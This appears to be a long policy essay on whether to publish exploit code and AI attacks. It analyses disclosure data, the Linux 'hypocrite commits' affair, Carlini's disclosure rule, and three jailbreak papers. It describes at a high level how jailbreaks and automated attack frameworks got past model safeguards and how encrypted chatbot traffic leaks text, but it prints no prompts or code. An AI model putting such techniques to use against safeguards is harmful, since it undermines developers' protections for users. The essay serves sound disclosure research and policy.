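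### The Exchange exploit on GitHub

In March 2021 Microsoft patched a set of flaws in its Exchange mail server, known as ProxyLogon, that Chinese state-sponsored groups were already exploiting. About a week later, a researcher reverse-engineered the patches to build a proof-of-concept exploit and posted it on GitHub, a code-sharing site that Microsoft owns. GitHub removed it within six hours, according to The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* (2021). Copies stayed online elsewhere, and GitHub later let people upload the code again.

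GitHub said it removed the exploit code for breaking its acceptable-use policy. SecurityWeek reported that some in the industry suspected another reason, since similar exploits for other companies' products had stayed up. In *GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community*, the security company Tenable objected that the removal stopped defenders from analysing the exploit while attackers kept breaking into servers.

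The removal probably did little good. State groups had working exploits before the researcher did, and six hours was enough for anyone watching to save a copy. It may have slowed some less attentive attackers. The site's owner also made the vulnerable product, so any decision looked self-interested.

After a public consultation, GitHub announced new rules in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021). The rules explicitly allow "dual-use" security research, which can serve both attack and defence, and GitHub assumes that people post it with good intentions. The rules forbid using the site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as downtime or data loss. Users can appeal against a restriction.

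GitHub's current policy, *Active Malware or Exploits*, lets the company restrict a particular copy of dual-use code in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when attackers are using GitHub to deliver it. GitHub usually puts the code behind a login and lifts the restriction later where feasible. The login stops malware from fetching the code automatically, but anyone with an account can still get it. GitHub also recommends, but does not require, that researchers label harmful code and give a contact address.

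This is a workable rule for a site that can't judge every upload. It leaves the researcher to decide whether to publish at all. GitHub justifies its openness with the "net benefit to the security community", but the policy cites no measurement of that benefit.

### The Kenna and Cyentia study

Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* (2021) is the most direct attempt to measure the effect of public attack code. Kenna sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first, and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, analysed its data. The study covered 59,695 flaws published from 2017 to 2020. It combined records of repairs at nearly 500 organisations with records of attacks from the security company Fortinet and other sources.

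Exploit code existed for 6.5% of the flaws, attackers had exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. So attackers had exploited about 20% of the flaws with public code and about 2.6% of the rest. Among exploited flaws, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, at six times as many organisations. This implies that they accounted for roughly nine-tenths of the recorded activity, although they made up only about a third of the exploited flaws.

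In the best-known result, exploitation ran an average of 98 days earlier when attack code came out before the patch than when the patch came first. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, a summary of the study, describes this as exploitation starting 98 days earlier. But the figure is an average shift in the whole curve of attack activity over time, so the first attack did not necessarily come 98 days sooner.

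The previous year's report, *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 6*, reported a shift of 47 days. It followed 473 exploited flaws from 2019 for about 15 months, while the later study followed its flaws for up to 24 months. The gap between the two curves widens over time, so a longer study gives a larger average. Suppose that, with early code, attacks reach 20% of their eventual total 30 days sooner, 40% 60 days sooner, and 60% 120 days sooner. A study that ends at the 40% mark would find an average shift of 45 days, and one that continues to 60% would find 70 days. Kenna Security warned readers not to make too much of the difference between 47 and 98 days.

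Releasing exploit code before a patch didn't appear to help defenders. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix flaws when the code came first, compared with 53 days when the patch came first. Security companies also released signatures later. Ed Bellis, Kenna's chief technology officer, said the research "should remove any doubt" that publishing code early harms defenders, according to Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start*.

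Some doubt remains because the study measured attacks from the day of the patch. Suppose flaws A and B become public on the same day and attackers begin to use both 60 days later. The vendor patches A immediately but takes 50 days to patch B, whose exploit is already public. Measured from the patch, attacks on A begin after 60 days and attacks on B after ten, although attackers moved equally fast. So part of the 98 days may reflect slow patches rather than any effect of the code.

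The comparison of repair times has a similar problem, because the study measured them from the day a flaw appeared in the public catalogue, even if no patch existed yet. Users without a patch had to wait for one, however alarmed they were. The ten-day difference therefore doesn't show that public code made anyone slower. It also doesn't contradict Arora and colleagues' finding that vendors release patches sooner after disclosure, because it measures when customers fixed their systems.

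### Whether the code causes the attacks

Exploit writers and attackers both prefer popular products and flaws that give an attacker a lot of control. Help Net Security reports that attackers used published exploits 30 times more often when the exploits let them run their own code on a remote machine. Differences that large between kinds of flaw could produce the 15-fold gap even if publishing code had no effect. The study would have to compare flaws of the same kind in similar products to show how much of the gap comes from publishing the code.

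Public code may also make attacks easier to see. A security product usually records an attack only once it has a signature for it, and whoever wrote the signature may have needed the exploit to do so. In Cyentia Institute's *I Once Called Vuln Researchers NVPs; Are They MVPs Instead?*, an analyst who worked on both studies concedes that early code might only reveal attacks that were already happening. In 2010, the same analyst had mocked publicity-seeking flaw finders as "Narcissistic Vulnerability Pimps".

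In the 2021 study, Kenna Security tested whether signatures merely uncovered existing attacks, which should produce a burst of detections on the day a signature appears. For 17% of flaws, somebody detected an attack that day, but that day accounted for less than 0.2% of all detections. Kenna took this as evidence that attacks spread slowly afterwards.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. If attacks came at a perfectly steady rate over two years, or about 730 days, any one day would have about 0.14% of the detections. The result is therefore compatible with attacks that were already running at full strength before anyone could see them. The later arrival of signatures for flaws with early code is more convincing, because a late signature can't make attacks visible early. It counts against this explanation but doesn't address the choice of flaws.

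The study also groups crash demonstrations and finished attack tools together, so researchers can't use it to decide which of them is safe to release. Sensors count exploitation attempts, even on machines that don't run the vulnerable software. For three-quarters of the exploited flaws in the 2019 data, sensors detected attempts in fewer than one in 11,000 organisations.

### Older studies of attacks after disclosure

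Data from decoy computers, called honeypots, allow a comparison that deals better with the choice of flaws. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so almost anything that reaches it is an attack. Researchers matched traffic recorded by 14 honeypots in nine weeks between November 2002 and December 2003 to 328 randomly selected flaws. They examined how attacks on the same flaw changed after it became public, and compared this with attacks on flaws that were still secret.

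Attacks increased after publication by an estimated 0.11 to 0.74 per machine per day, depending on the statistical method. Patching a public flaw appeared to either increase or reduce attacks, also depending on the method. Only 44 of the flaws attracted any attacks, and honeypots mostly miss attackers who choose their victims carefully, so neither 0.11 nor 0.74 is a reliable estimate.

When a flaw became public without a patch, the first attack came after 40 days on average, compared with 16 days when a patch was released with it. The patches apparently showed attackers where to look, and this was long before language models could help attackers read them.

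In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) used records that their employer, the security company Symantec, kept of the files that appeared on 11 million computers. When Symantec linked a malicious file to a flaw, they could search the records for the file's first appearance. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. Attacks on 15 of these flaws had reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of between two and 100,000.

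The top of that range is hard to interpret because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards, and this change in method could account for some of the measured increase. The study still gives good evidence that a secret exploit often stays with a few attackers who use it sparingly, and that disclosure brings in many others. It doesn't separate the effect of releasing attack code from the effect of announcing the vulnerability.

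Mitra and Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared flaws that finders announced to everyone immediately with flaws that they first reported privately, using 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms in 2006 and 2007. Attacks on the immediately announced flaws started sooner, reached more firms and ended sooner, but the total number of attacks was about the same for both groups.

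In an article for LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra argued that attackers gave up earlier because defenders had protected themselves earlier, and said their results did not show that limited disclosure is better. But the same number of attacks can do more damage if they come sooner, because an attack in the first week is more likely to reach a firm that has not yet protected itself. Full disclosure also had a larger effect in periods when people reported many flaws, possibly because attackers took advantage of overworked security teams.

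None of these studies isolates the effect of releasing code. In all of them, attacks came sooner after fuller or earlier publication, so publication probably has some causal effect. The studies don't show how large that effect is, or whether withholding only the code would avoid most of it.

### An experiment that could settle it

A randomised trial could answer the question. Researchers who already planned to publish code for patched flaws would randomly assign each flaw's code to be released on the day of the patch or, say, 60 days later. Each flaw's description would come out at the same time in both groups. Random assignment would spread popular and severe flaws evenly between the groups, so the choice of flaws would not bias the comparison.

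The trial would also need sensors that keep old traffic or files, so that analysts could search them once a signature existed, as Bilge and Dumitras did with Symantec's records. Otherwise, attacks could seem to start earlier only because someone had learned to recognise them. The main outcome should be successful break-ins, with time measured from when the description is published.

If attackers exploit 20% of flaws when attack code is released immediately, a randomised trial would need about 900 flaws in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15% when release is delayed. At the 2017 to 2020 rate, that is almost two years' worth of the flaws that got public code. Maintainers of a large exploit collection could run a smaller trial by randomising when they add new exploits. This would be easier to justify ethically than withholding a patch or a warning, because every user would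 have both from the first day.

### What withholding code achieves in 2026

Withholding code gives users time only if attackers need that time to write their own. For some flaws, it never gave users much. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced the patch dates for 500 public exploits of severe flaws published since 2015 and found that 14% had appeared before the patch and half within a month after it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites Ablon and Bogart's finding that people needed about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into an exploit.

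Language models can now do much of this work from a patch or an advisory, which is why Project Zero assumes that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as the patch appears. An October 2026 experiment gives some idea of how well they do it. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, gave AI agents 209 publicly known memory flaws and the technical record of how each program failed. The agents had to reproduce the failure in one task and repair it in the other:

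| Model | Flaws attacked successfully | Flaws repaired successfully |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

For flaws like these, a crash demonstration gives little extra help to anyone who has a good model and the failure record. A complete exploit may still be worth withholding, because taking control of a machine is harder than crashing a program.

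Heldt and colleagues also tested agents in five software environments whose weaknesses had no public description or fix. Some of these weaknesses were real flaws that the researchers had reported privately and vendors had not yet patched. On a scale from 0 to 1, average attack scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.60 and repair scores from 0 to 0.50. Repair scores were higher in two environments and attack scores in three. The two tasks had different scoring rules, so the gaps don't measure how much AI favours either side. The lower scores also don't prove that secrecy protected the private flaws, which may just have been harder.

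Another reason to be careful is that a patch can stop one exploit and leave another working. This happened in 92 of the 524 tests in which a defending agent had stopped the original exploit. Schneier argued in 2001 that demonstration code is needed to check a patch. These results suggest that one demonstration isn't enough, and that whoever writes the patch should also have variations on the attack. But the finder can give those to the vendor privately.

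Attackers have become more capable, but they do not yet exploit a larger share of flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the number of flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. This figure isn't comparable with Kenna's 3.7%, which came from different sources and an earlier period.

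When the number of flaws doubles and the share exploited holds steady, about twice as many are exploited, roughly 1,400 instead of 700. Attackers may also take months to get to the most recent flaws. But if a shortage of exploits had been the main limit on attackers, making exploits easier to write should have raised the share. In Kenna's data, attackers had also ignored four-fifths of the flaws with public exploit code. They seem to be limited at least as much by which targets are worth the effort as by the supply of exploits.

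Murphy and Stone argue that many companies have been safe mainly because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI makes each extra attack easier to carry out, so these companies will face more attacks, and faster ones. They are also slow to patch. A UK government survey found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

AI has reduced both the benefit of withholding exploit code and the benefit of releasing it, because competent attackers and defenders can both ask a model for an exploit. Public code now matters most to people who lack the skill or access to do this. The defenders in this group are often companies that are slow to install patches, and they are unlikely to run an exploit against their own systems, while the attackers are the people most likely to use whatever they can download.

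There is a good case for delaying the public release of complete exploits for widely used software until most users have updated. The finder can publish a description of the flaw and a check for vulnerable systems alongside the patch, and share the exploit code with the vendor and with companies that write detection signatures. If attackers are already sharing equivalent code, waiting protects few people, and defenders urgently need to study the code. When a vendor denies that a flaw exists, the finder can ask an independent coordinator to confirm it before resorting to publishing the code.

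### Attack code and prompts for AI systems

A list of working jailbreak prompts is a finished exploit in most respects, because the user only has to copy the text. A program that writes new prompts and tests them automatically is closer to Metasploit, because it stays useful after a developer blocks any particular prompt.

Evidence from software security doesn't show how many people would use a working AI attack if it were released, but it suggests that what matters most is whether the release comes before or after the fix. A set of prompts for attacking hosted models becomes much less useful once all the affected developers have trained their classifiers on it. Releasing prompts for an open-weight model is like releasing a software exploit before the patch, however long the release is delayed, because the developer can't repair the copies people have downloaded.

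The usual reasons for public code are also weaker here. A few companies run most of the leading hosted models, so a researcher can give the prompts directly to the people who need them for detection. A developer that keeps records of requests can then search them for earlier use of the attack. The developer could also measure the effect of publication by comparing use before and after, without waiting for a detection signature. To convince outsiders that the attack is real, the researcher can let an independent tester run the prompts and publish the success rate.

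Testing is again the best argument for wider access. A small company that builds a product on somebody else's model needs to know whether its safeguards work, but it may not be on anyone's list of trusted recipients. The researcher could give it access to a testing service that reports results without revealing the prompts, or share the prompts with companies that can show why they need them.

Fixed lists have another weakness as tests, because a developer can train a model to refuse the published prompts without making it any safer against new ones. Heldt and colleagues faced a similar problem with their software tasks, since future models could learn the answers from a public release and appear more capable than they are. They published anonymised results and the analysis scripts but withheld the exploits, patches and agents' logs, and invited other researchers to request access. A researcher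 with a large set of jailbreak prompts could likewise keep some private to test whether a repair works on prompts the developer has never seen.

The comparison with exploits is less helpful for tools that use AI to attack people. GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) proposed treating deepfake tools much like exploit code, banning actively harmful projects but allowing dual-use ones shared for research. GitHub pointed out that security researchers study exploit code to build tools that detect malware. Deepfake code can also help people build detectors. But no patch will follow its release, so a researcher deciding whether to publish it has to give more weight to possible abuse than one publishing an exploit for a patched flaw.

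## Publishing an attack as an academic paper

Academic researchers have a special reason to release code, because other scientists are supposed to be able to repeat their experiments. Offensive-AI laboratories, which build attacks to study them, also need publications to win grants and train students. A student can't earn a doctorate with a private report to a company, even though the report may protect more people than a paper would.

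### Why academics build attacks

Yisroel Mirsky heads the Offensive AI Research Lab, which started in 2020 at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. The lab argues in *What is Offensive AI?* that criminals already use AI and don't share its researchers' ethics, so defenders should anticipate and prepare for the next attack instead of reacting to each one. The lab aims to identify and mitigate threats "before they become mainstream".

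Florian Tramèr's group at ETH Zurich, the SPY Lab, gives a more technical reason. It designs attacks to find out how a system performs in the worst case, so that it can understand and improve the system's safety. A filter that stops 99 of every 100 harmful requests looks good on average, but an attacker only needs to find one request that it misses.

Nicholas Carlini, who now works at Anthropic, writes in *Why I attack* (2024) that he attacks systems mostly because he enjoys solving puzzles. He also thinks the work matters, because nobody can fix a system without knowing that it is broken. Testing a defence properly requires an attack designed to break that particular defence, so no standard test can show that it is secure.

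These are good reasons to build attacks, but they don't determine how much to publish. A laboratory that finds threats before they become mainstream can't also assume that most criminals already know about them, and the further ahead of attackers it is, the more they may learn from its paper.

An employer may also want to influence what its researchers publish. Willison reports in *Career Update* that Carlini moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic partly because of friction over publishing his research.

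### Carlini's rule for when to publish

Carlini places each vulnerability on a scale from easily patched to unpatchable. The easier it is to patch, the longer he thinks the finder should wait for the repair. If nobody can patch it, he favours publishing quickly, because more people will come to rely on the broken system in the meantime. Here is how he handled five of his own findings:

| Finding | What Carlini did | Possible repair |
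|---|---|---|
| A way to copy part of a ChatGPT model for a few hundred dollars | Told OpenAI and published after its fix | OpenAI could change its service |
| A way to extract training data from ChatGPT | Gave OpenAI 90 days | OpenAI could change its service |
| A way to tamper with training images for under $100 | Told the owners of the affected datasets, who added checks before he published | Each owner could protect only its own dataset |
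| A way around Glaze, which alters artists' images to stop AI models learning from them | Sent the developers a draft to check for errors, but did not wait for a fix | A new version could not protect images already online |
| A flaw in the enrolment system at Berkeley, where he was a student | Kept it private for four years | The fix was simple, but nobody who had built the system was still there |

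Another researcher independently discovered the model-copying attack and published it a week after Carlini's team did. A much longer embargo would therefore have failed.

The Berkeley case fits the rule less well. The flaw could be patched in theory but not in practice, which should have been a reason to publish. Carlini stayed silent because students had to use the system, so a warning would have helped only attackers. The decision depended on whether the people at risk could act on the information.

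Carlini wrote his essay after Ben Zhao, a University of Chicago professor whose lab developed Glaze, criticised him to an online group of 15,000 people. Carlini answered that anyone could download images altered by Glaze, wait for someone to break the defence, and then train a model on them. He argued that each day of delay in publishing an attack would lead more artists to release work in the belief that Glaze protected it.

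This is a strong argument for warning artists immediately but a weaker one for explaining the attack in full, because some people who want to copy an artist's style could not have worked out the attack themselves. A warning comes too late for artists whose images are already online, and publishing the method lets more people misuse their work. But Carlini considered the attack quite simple, and if he was right, withholding the details would not have protected the images for long.

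### Tampering with medical scans

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) showed that software could realistically add signs of lung cancer to a patient's CT scan, or remove them. Three radiologists who didn't know about the tampering diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added tumours, and judged 94% of the patients whose tumours had been removed to be healthy. Even after the researchers explained the attack, the radiologists misdiagnosed 60% of the first group and 87% of the second, so warning doctors would not be enough.

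The researchers also tested a hospital's network with the hospital's permission, using a scan of a medical dummy. They found that scans crossed the internal network unencrypted, and reported this to the hospital's IT staff and the company that supplied its imaging software. The company, which had over 2,000 installations, replied that hospitals using its software didn't turn on encryption because "it is not common practice". Some older scanners and databases could not support encryption.

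Mirsky and colleagues recommended encryption and digital signatures, which would reveal whether anyone had changed a scan after the machine made it. The standard file format for scans already allowed signatures, but the researchers had not seen an imaging network that used them. Each hospital would have to change its settings, replace some old equipment and check that its doctors' viewing software verified the signatures, because no company could make all these changes centrally. An embargo until every hospital had finished could have lasted many years.

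The paper therefore appeared while hospitals were still exposed. Mirsky and colleagues also released their source code, the altered scans and a video of the network test so that others could reproduce and extend the work. *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) started from the attack and compared ways to detect altered scans. Ben-Gurion University lists a 2026 study by Mirsky and others on the security of such defences. *Dr. Yisroel Mirsky*, a profile by the Zuckerman STEM Leadership Program, one of his funders, reports that several health organisations and the US Food and Drug Administration turned to his publications for guidance.

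The attack attracted people who work on defence, as Mirsky's laboratory hopes its research will. Whether hospitals became safer depends on how many turned on encryption or signatures, and neither the later papers nor the profile gives a number.

Publishing the warning is easier to justify than publishing the code. Hospitals needed to know that a realistic attack was possible, and people building detectors needed altered scans to practise on. The code lets detector builders produce new test scans, but it also saves work for an intruder already inside a hospital's network. The researchers could have given the code to detection specialists on request and still published everything hospitals needed.

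### Reading encrypted chatbot traffic

The second case went more like an ordinary software disclosure. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) found that the sizes of the encrypted messages carrying a chatbot's answer can reveal enough to guess the text. The team, which again included Mirsky, accurately reconstructed 29% of one assistant's responses and identified the topic of 55%.

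The researchers examined 16 services and found that 11 were vulnerable and three more might have been. They contacted the vendors of all 16 and suggested three fixes. A vendor could add random padding to each message, send words in larger groups, or send the whole answer at once. Padding uses more bandwidth, and the other two make the chatbot feel slower. None of the fixes requires users to install anything.

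In March 2024, the month the paper came out, Cloudflare confirmed in *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* that the Ben-Gurion researchers had contacted the company, and described how it had responded. The first version of the paper stated that many vendors, including OpenAI and Microsoft, "have" the weakness, but in the version published at the USENIX Security conference, Weiss and colleagues wrote that these vendors "had" it before the disclosure.

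The repairs didn't remove the wider problem. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a later attack that looks for sensitive topics in encrypted traffic instead of reconstructing sentences. For many models, every conversation the attack flagged was about the target topic, but it found only 5% to 20% of the conversations on that topic. The researchers tested three defences, which all weakened the attack but didn't stop it. Some providers introduced initial countermeasures after the researchers contacted them. Microsoft's blog post on the work, also titled *Whisper Leak* (2025), describes it as part of a line of research that includes the 2024 attack.

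Both Ben-Gurion teams told the affected companies, but the results depended on who could fix the problem. A chatbot company could change its own servers within weeks, so it made sense to give it that time. The imaging company, however, could only advise thousands of hospitals. Publishing the general weakness in the chatbots was useful even after the repair, because other researchers later found related leaks that the first fixes had not covered.

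### The Linux experiment at the University of Minnesota

Mirsky's team asked the hospital for permission before testing its network. In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota experimented on Linux's maintainers without asking them. Under false names, they submitted a few patches that looked like small improvements but would have introduced vulnerabilities, to see whether reviewers would notice. They called these patches "hypocrite commits" (a commit is a recorded change to a program's code).

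Wu and Lu said they warned the maintainers before anyone could add the flawed changes to Linux. The 2021 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted their paper.

Universities have ethics boards that review research on people. Wu and Lu didn't consult theirs at first because they considered the experiment a study of software and its review process. They went to the board only after critics had seen a summary of the paper. The board agreed that this was not research on human subjects and exempted it from full review.

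This was a mistake, because the experiment tested the maintainers' judgement and used their time without their consent. In April 2021, after more dubious patches arrived from the university, the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman announced that he would stop accepting its contributions. Wu and Lu withdrew the paper. Kernel developers then rechecked more than 400 earlier patches from the university and found that most were sound. This extra work also fell on people who had never agreed to take part.

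Researchers already had guidance that should have alerted them to the problem. The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, adapted the principles of medical research ethics to computing. Under its principles, researchers should respect the people affected, weigh harms against benefits, distribute both fairly, and respect the law and the public interest. The report covers anyone the research could harm, even people who wouldn't be considered experimental subjects, so it hardly matters whether the Linux experiment was officially a study of people or of patches.

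The review also came too late, because the maintainers had already received the false patches by the time the ethics board and the conference considered the experiment. A conference can't undo a harmful experiment by refusing to publish it. Wu and Lu could have asked a few senior maintainers for permission in advance and agreed on a way to stop the patches, much as companies do when they hire someone to test their staff.

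Wu later worked with Bai on a study of Linux that needed no deception. *Towards More Effective Responsible Disclosure for Vulnerability Research*, presented at a 2023 workshop on ethics in security, compared public emails with the record of changes to Linux. All 100 recent vulnerabilities in the study had appeared in a public report before the fix, although Linux had a private channel for reporting them. Some of this may be because Linux developers usually post a proposed fix on a public mailing list before anyone adds it to the code. Even so, a researcher who reports a flaw "to the maintainers" has not necessarily kept it private.

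### What conferences require

The Menlo Report also tells researchers to reduce harm, which can be a reason to withhold an attack, and to be transparent about their methods, which is a reason to release it. The main conferences deal with this conflict differently.

The IEEE symposium set up a research ethics committee after the Linux affair. Since 2022, its calls for papers have asked authors who have found a vulnerability to explain what they have done, or will do, to protect users. The organisers consider it reasonable to tell the vendor 45 to 90 days before publication, and they accept a longer embargo only in exceptional cases. Authors may submit the paper before they notify the vendor, so a reviewer can learn of a flaw before the vendor does. The risk is small because the few reviewers have promised confidentiality, but authors could avoid it by notifying the vendor first.

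USENIX Security has required every paper to discuss its ethics since the 2025 conference. It also requires a statement on open science. It expects authors to share their **artefacts**, such as code, data and models, unless they give a good reason not to, which can include possible harm. A separate committee checks artefacts and awards badges to papers whose results it can reproduce.

Machine-learning conferences leave more to the authors. In 2025, NeurIPS required a checklist covering code, data and safeguards for releasing anything with a high risk of misuse. Authors could answer that they had not released their code and explain why. ICML required a statement on the paper's wider impact, but offered a standard sentence for authors who saw nothing they needed to highlight. That sentence is fine for a paper on faster training, but reviewers should insist on more when a paper includes a working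 jailbreak.

A committee can let reviewers examine sensitive material in confidence, then allow the authors to publish a reduced version. This keeps the details from the public while letting someone outside the team check them. It works less well after publication, because later researchers have to ask the authors for access, and the authors may refuse, move jobs or stop answering email.

The rules are also limited because AI researchers often post a paper online months before any committee has seen it, and some never submit it to a conference. By the time an ethics reviewer asks for changes to the official version, the prompts or code may already be public.

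### Three jailbreak papers

Three papers on jailbreaks took different approaches to disclosure. Zou, Wang and colleagues (*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, 2023) told OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others about their attack before publishing the method and code. Owiredu-Ashley (*ADVERSA*, March 2026) withheld the successful prompts but notified no company. Riegler and Strümke (*Position*, May 2026) released their attack framework but not the harmful answers it had produced.

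| Paper | Notified companies before publication | Released | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Yes | Method and code | No part of the method |
| Owiredu-Ashley | No | Evaluation code, conversation logs and a model that writes attacks | Attack prompts and descriptions of two of the five test goals |
| Riegler and Strümke | Not mentioned in their ethics statement | Framework, including attack strategies and scoring rules | Answers from the attacked models |

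Zou and colleagues argued that their attack was straightforward, resembled earlier ones, and was within reach of any dedicated team. That is a good reason to think secrecy would not have stopped skilled attackers. It gives little reason to think the same of people who could run the code but not write it.

Telling the companies first gave them a chance to block the examples in the paper, but the code could generate new ones. The release did make further research easier. For instance, Owiredu-Ashley trained an attack model partly on the 520 harmful requests that Zou and colleagues had published as a test set. Models in 2023 were also less capable than those of 2026, so an attacker who got past their safeguards gained less. A researcher today therefore can't justify the same kind of release just by citing the 2023 one.

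Owiredu-Ashley, an independent researcher, tested three leading models in 15 conversations and got past their safeguards in four, three times on the first message. The paper leaves out the exact prompts on the grounds that they could help attackers and would add little for researchers, who can request them privately.

That would be a sensible reason if the paper had not also announced the release of the model that wrote the prompts. Someone who has the model doesn't need the four withheld prompts, because it can write new ones for other goals. The model has 70 billion parameters and ran on four expensive processors in the experiment, which would put off some casual users, but it is still more useful to an attacker than the prompts.

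The paper is also unclear about the logs. It says they contain the prompts and the models' responses, and lists them among the released material. Elsewhere it says that the prompts are withheld and that the generated content was not distributed. These statements are consistent only if the public logs leave out most of each conversation, in which case other researchers can't check how the responses were scored.

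Owiredu-Ashley did not notify any company because the successful prompts used general approaches that other papers had already described. But a developer may know about an approach without knowing that a particular version still works on its newest model. If the exact prompts would help an attacker, they would probably help the developer too, and sending them privately takes little effort.

A researcher may have reason to expect a poor response from a developer, but that doesn't justify skipping the email. The successes involved a phishing email, a fake academic abstract and a script for flooding a server with traffic. Existing tools can largely produce these, so a developer might have rated them as minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also found that a researcher can't count on having a reliable way to report a jailbreak.

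Riegler and Strümke used several copies of a small open-weight model to send 225 attacks to each of two older commercial models. By their count, 45.8% of the attacks on GPT-4o produced harmful content that someone could act on, and none of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 did.

They gave three reasons for an open release. First, anyone able to read the paper and run a small model could already build something similar. Second, restricting access would hurt poorly funded defenders more than well-funded attackers, and would leave outsiders dependent on the companies whose safety claims they want to test. Third, a delay would slow defenders as well as attackers.

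The second reason is the best of the three. A hospital or a small regulator may need to test a model without asking its maker for permission, and a public framework lets it do so. But a delay would do these defenders little harm if the researchers gave early access to those who asked.

Riegler and Strümke's own results weaken their first reason. In a separate experiment, the small model searched for nine flaws they had planted in a test program. With the full framework, the system found all nine. Without the framework's hand-written parts, the model triggered none and correctly pointed to the code behind only two. Riegler and Strümke conclude that much of the capability lies in the framework, which took months of work and specialist knowledge to build. They accept that this expertise is a real barrier for the typical attacker, but publishing the framework lowers that barrier.

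The uplift may still be small. The researchers wrote parts of the flaw-finding system by hand specifically for a program of about 260 lines, so an attacker would have to redo much of that work for real software. The jailbreak part depends less on its target, but both commercial models were out of date by mid-2026. The researchers chose not to test newer ones, so the paper doesn't show how much the framework would help against a current model.

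Withholding the harmful answers is easier to justify, since a defender can test a new model without reading them. It doesn't stop a determined attacker from getting such answers, because anyone with access to the target model can use the framework to produce new ones. It also makes the main result harder to check. One person judged which answers were harmful, in a single pass, and kept no record of the individual decisions.

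A later version of the paper is easier to check. Reviewers receive the full logs, including the answers, and other researchers can ask for the harmful ones. The team also used a published scoring method and found the same gap between the two models. This is close to what a conference should want from an attack paper, because outsiders can check the claim without everyone receiving the dangerous text.

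Riegler and Strümke should have tested the framework once more before releasing it. They could have run it privately against a few current models and sent the results to the developers. If the framework had failed, they would have had much better evidence that releasing it was safe. If it had worked, the developers could have started on a defence before anyone else had the code.

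## Deciding to withhold all or part of an attack

Conferences exist to publish papers, though they may let authors leave out a dangerous detail. When an attack could do very great harm, many AI safety researchers instead default to withholding it. They argue that some harms are catastrophic and irreversible, that some weaknesses have no patch, that few people could find certain techniques unaided, and that nobody can undo a publication. Security researchers have heard arguments for secrecy before, mostly from vendors, and have a reply to each of these points.

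### Catastrophic harm

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which describes several ways true information can help someone do harm. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a skilled person needs. An attention hazard comes from pointing to a danger that is already public, because this can show a wrongdoer which of many methods are worth trying.

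Publishing a jailbreak can reveal both data (the working prompts) and an idea (the principle behind them), and a headline can draw attention to a model with weak safeguards. A researcher who withholds only the prompts addresses only the first of these three hazards.

Bostrom argued that threats to humanity's survival deserve substantial concern even if they are very unlikely. Similar reasoning can apply to smaller catastrophes. Suppose that publishing a jailbreak adds a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people. On average, that is ten deaths. But suppose the paper also leads developers to repair their safeguards, which lowers the chance by two in a million. Publication then saves ten lives on average. A huge possible harm makes it worse to publish wrongly and worse to withhold wrongly, so the researcher still has to judge whether publication would raise or lower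 the risk.

Security researchers reply that secrecy protects negligent developers. A developer whose model gives out weapons advice benefits when the attack stays secret, just as software vendors benefited from secrecy about their flaws before full disclosure.

Bostrom took this concern seriously. Policies that restrict information have often served special interests, and people whose status depends on access to secrets are likely to see publication as a threat. Clumsy suppression can also backfire. *Spycatcher*, a book Bostrom called rather dull, became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Bostrom thought the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as though it didn't exist. Researchers can use his paper as a list of dangers to check for, but it doesn't recommend secrecy as a general rule.

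### Weaknesses that are hard to fix or hard to find

If a weakness has no patch, a published attack can keep working for as long as people run the system. AI safety researchers see this as a reason to withhold the attack, but Carlini sees it as a reason to publish, because more people start relying on the broken system every day that nobody warns them.

Whether to publish an attack before a patch exists depends on what defenders can do without one. They might be able to stop using the system for dangerous tasks, limit what it can reach, or watch more closely for misuse. If so, they need a warning, and a private report reaches only the people the researcher thinks to contact. It would probably miss a small company that has put its own classifier in front of an open-weight model.

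The security company Elastic defends publication in *Why we release our security research*, but it treats AI-made faces and messages as attacks on human perception. Because teaching people to be suspicious is slow and new internet users keep arriving, Elastic accepts that not every dangerous model has to be readily available.

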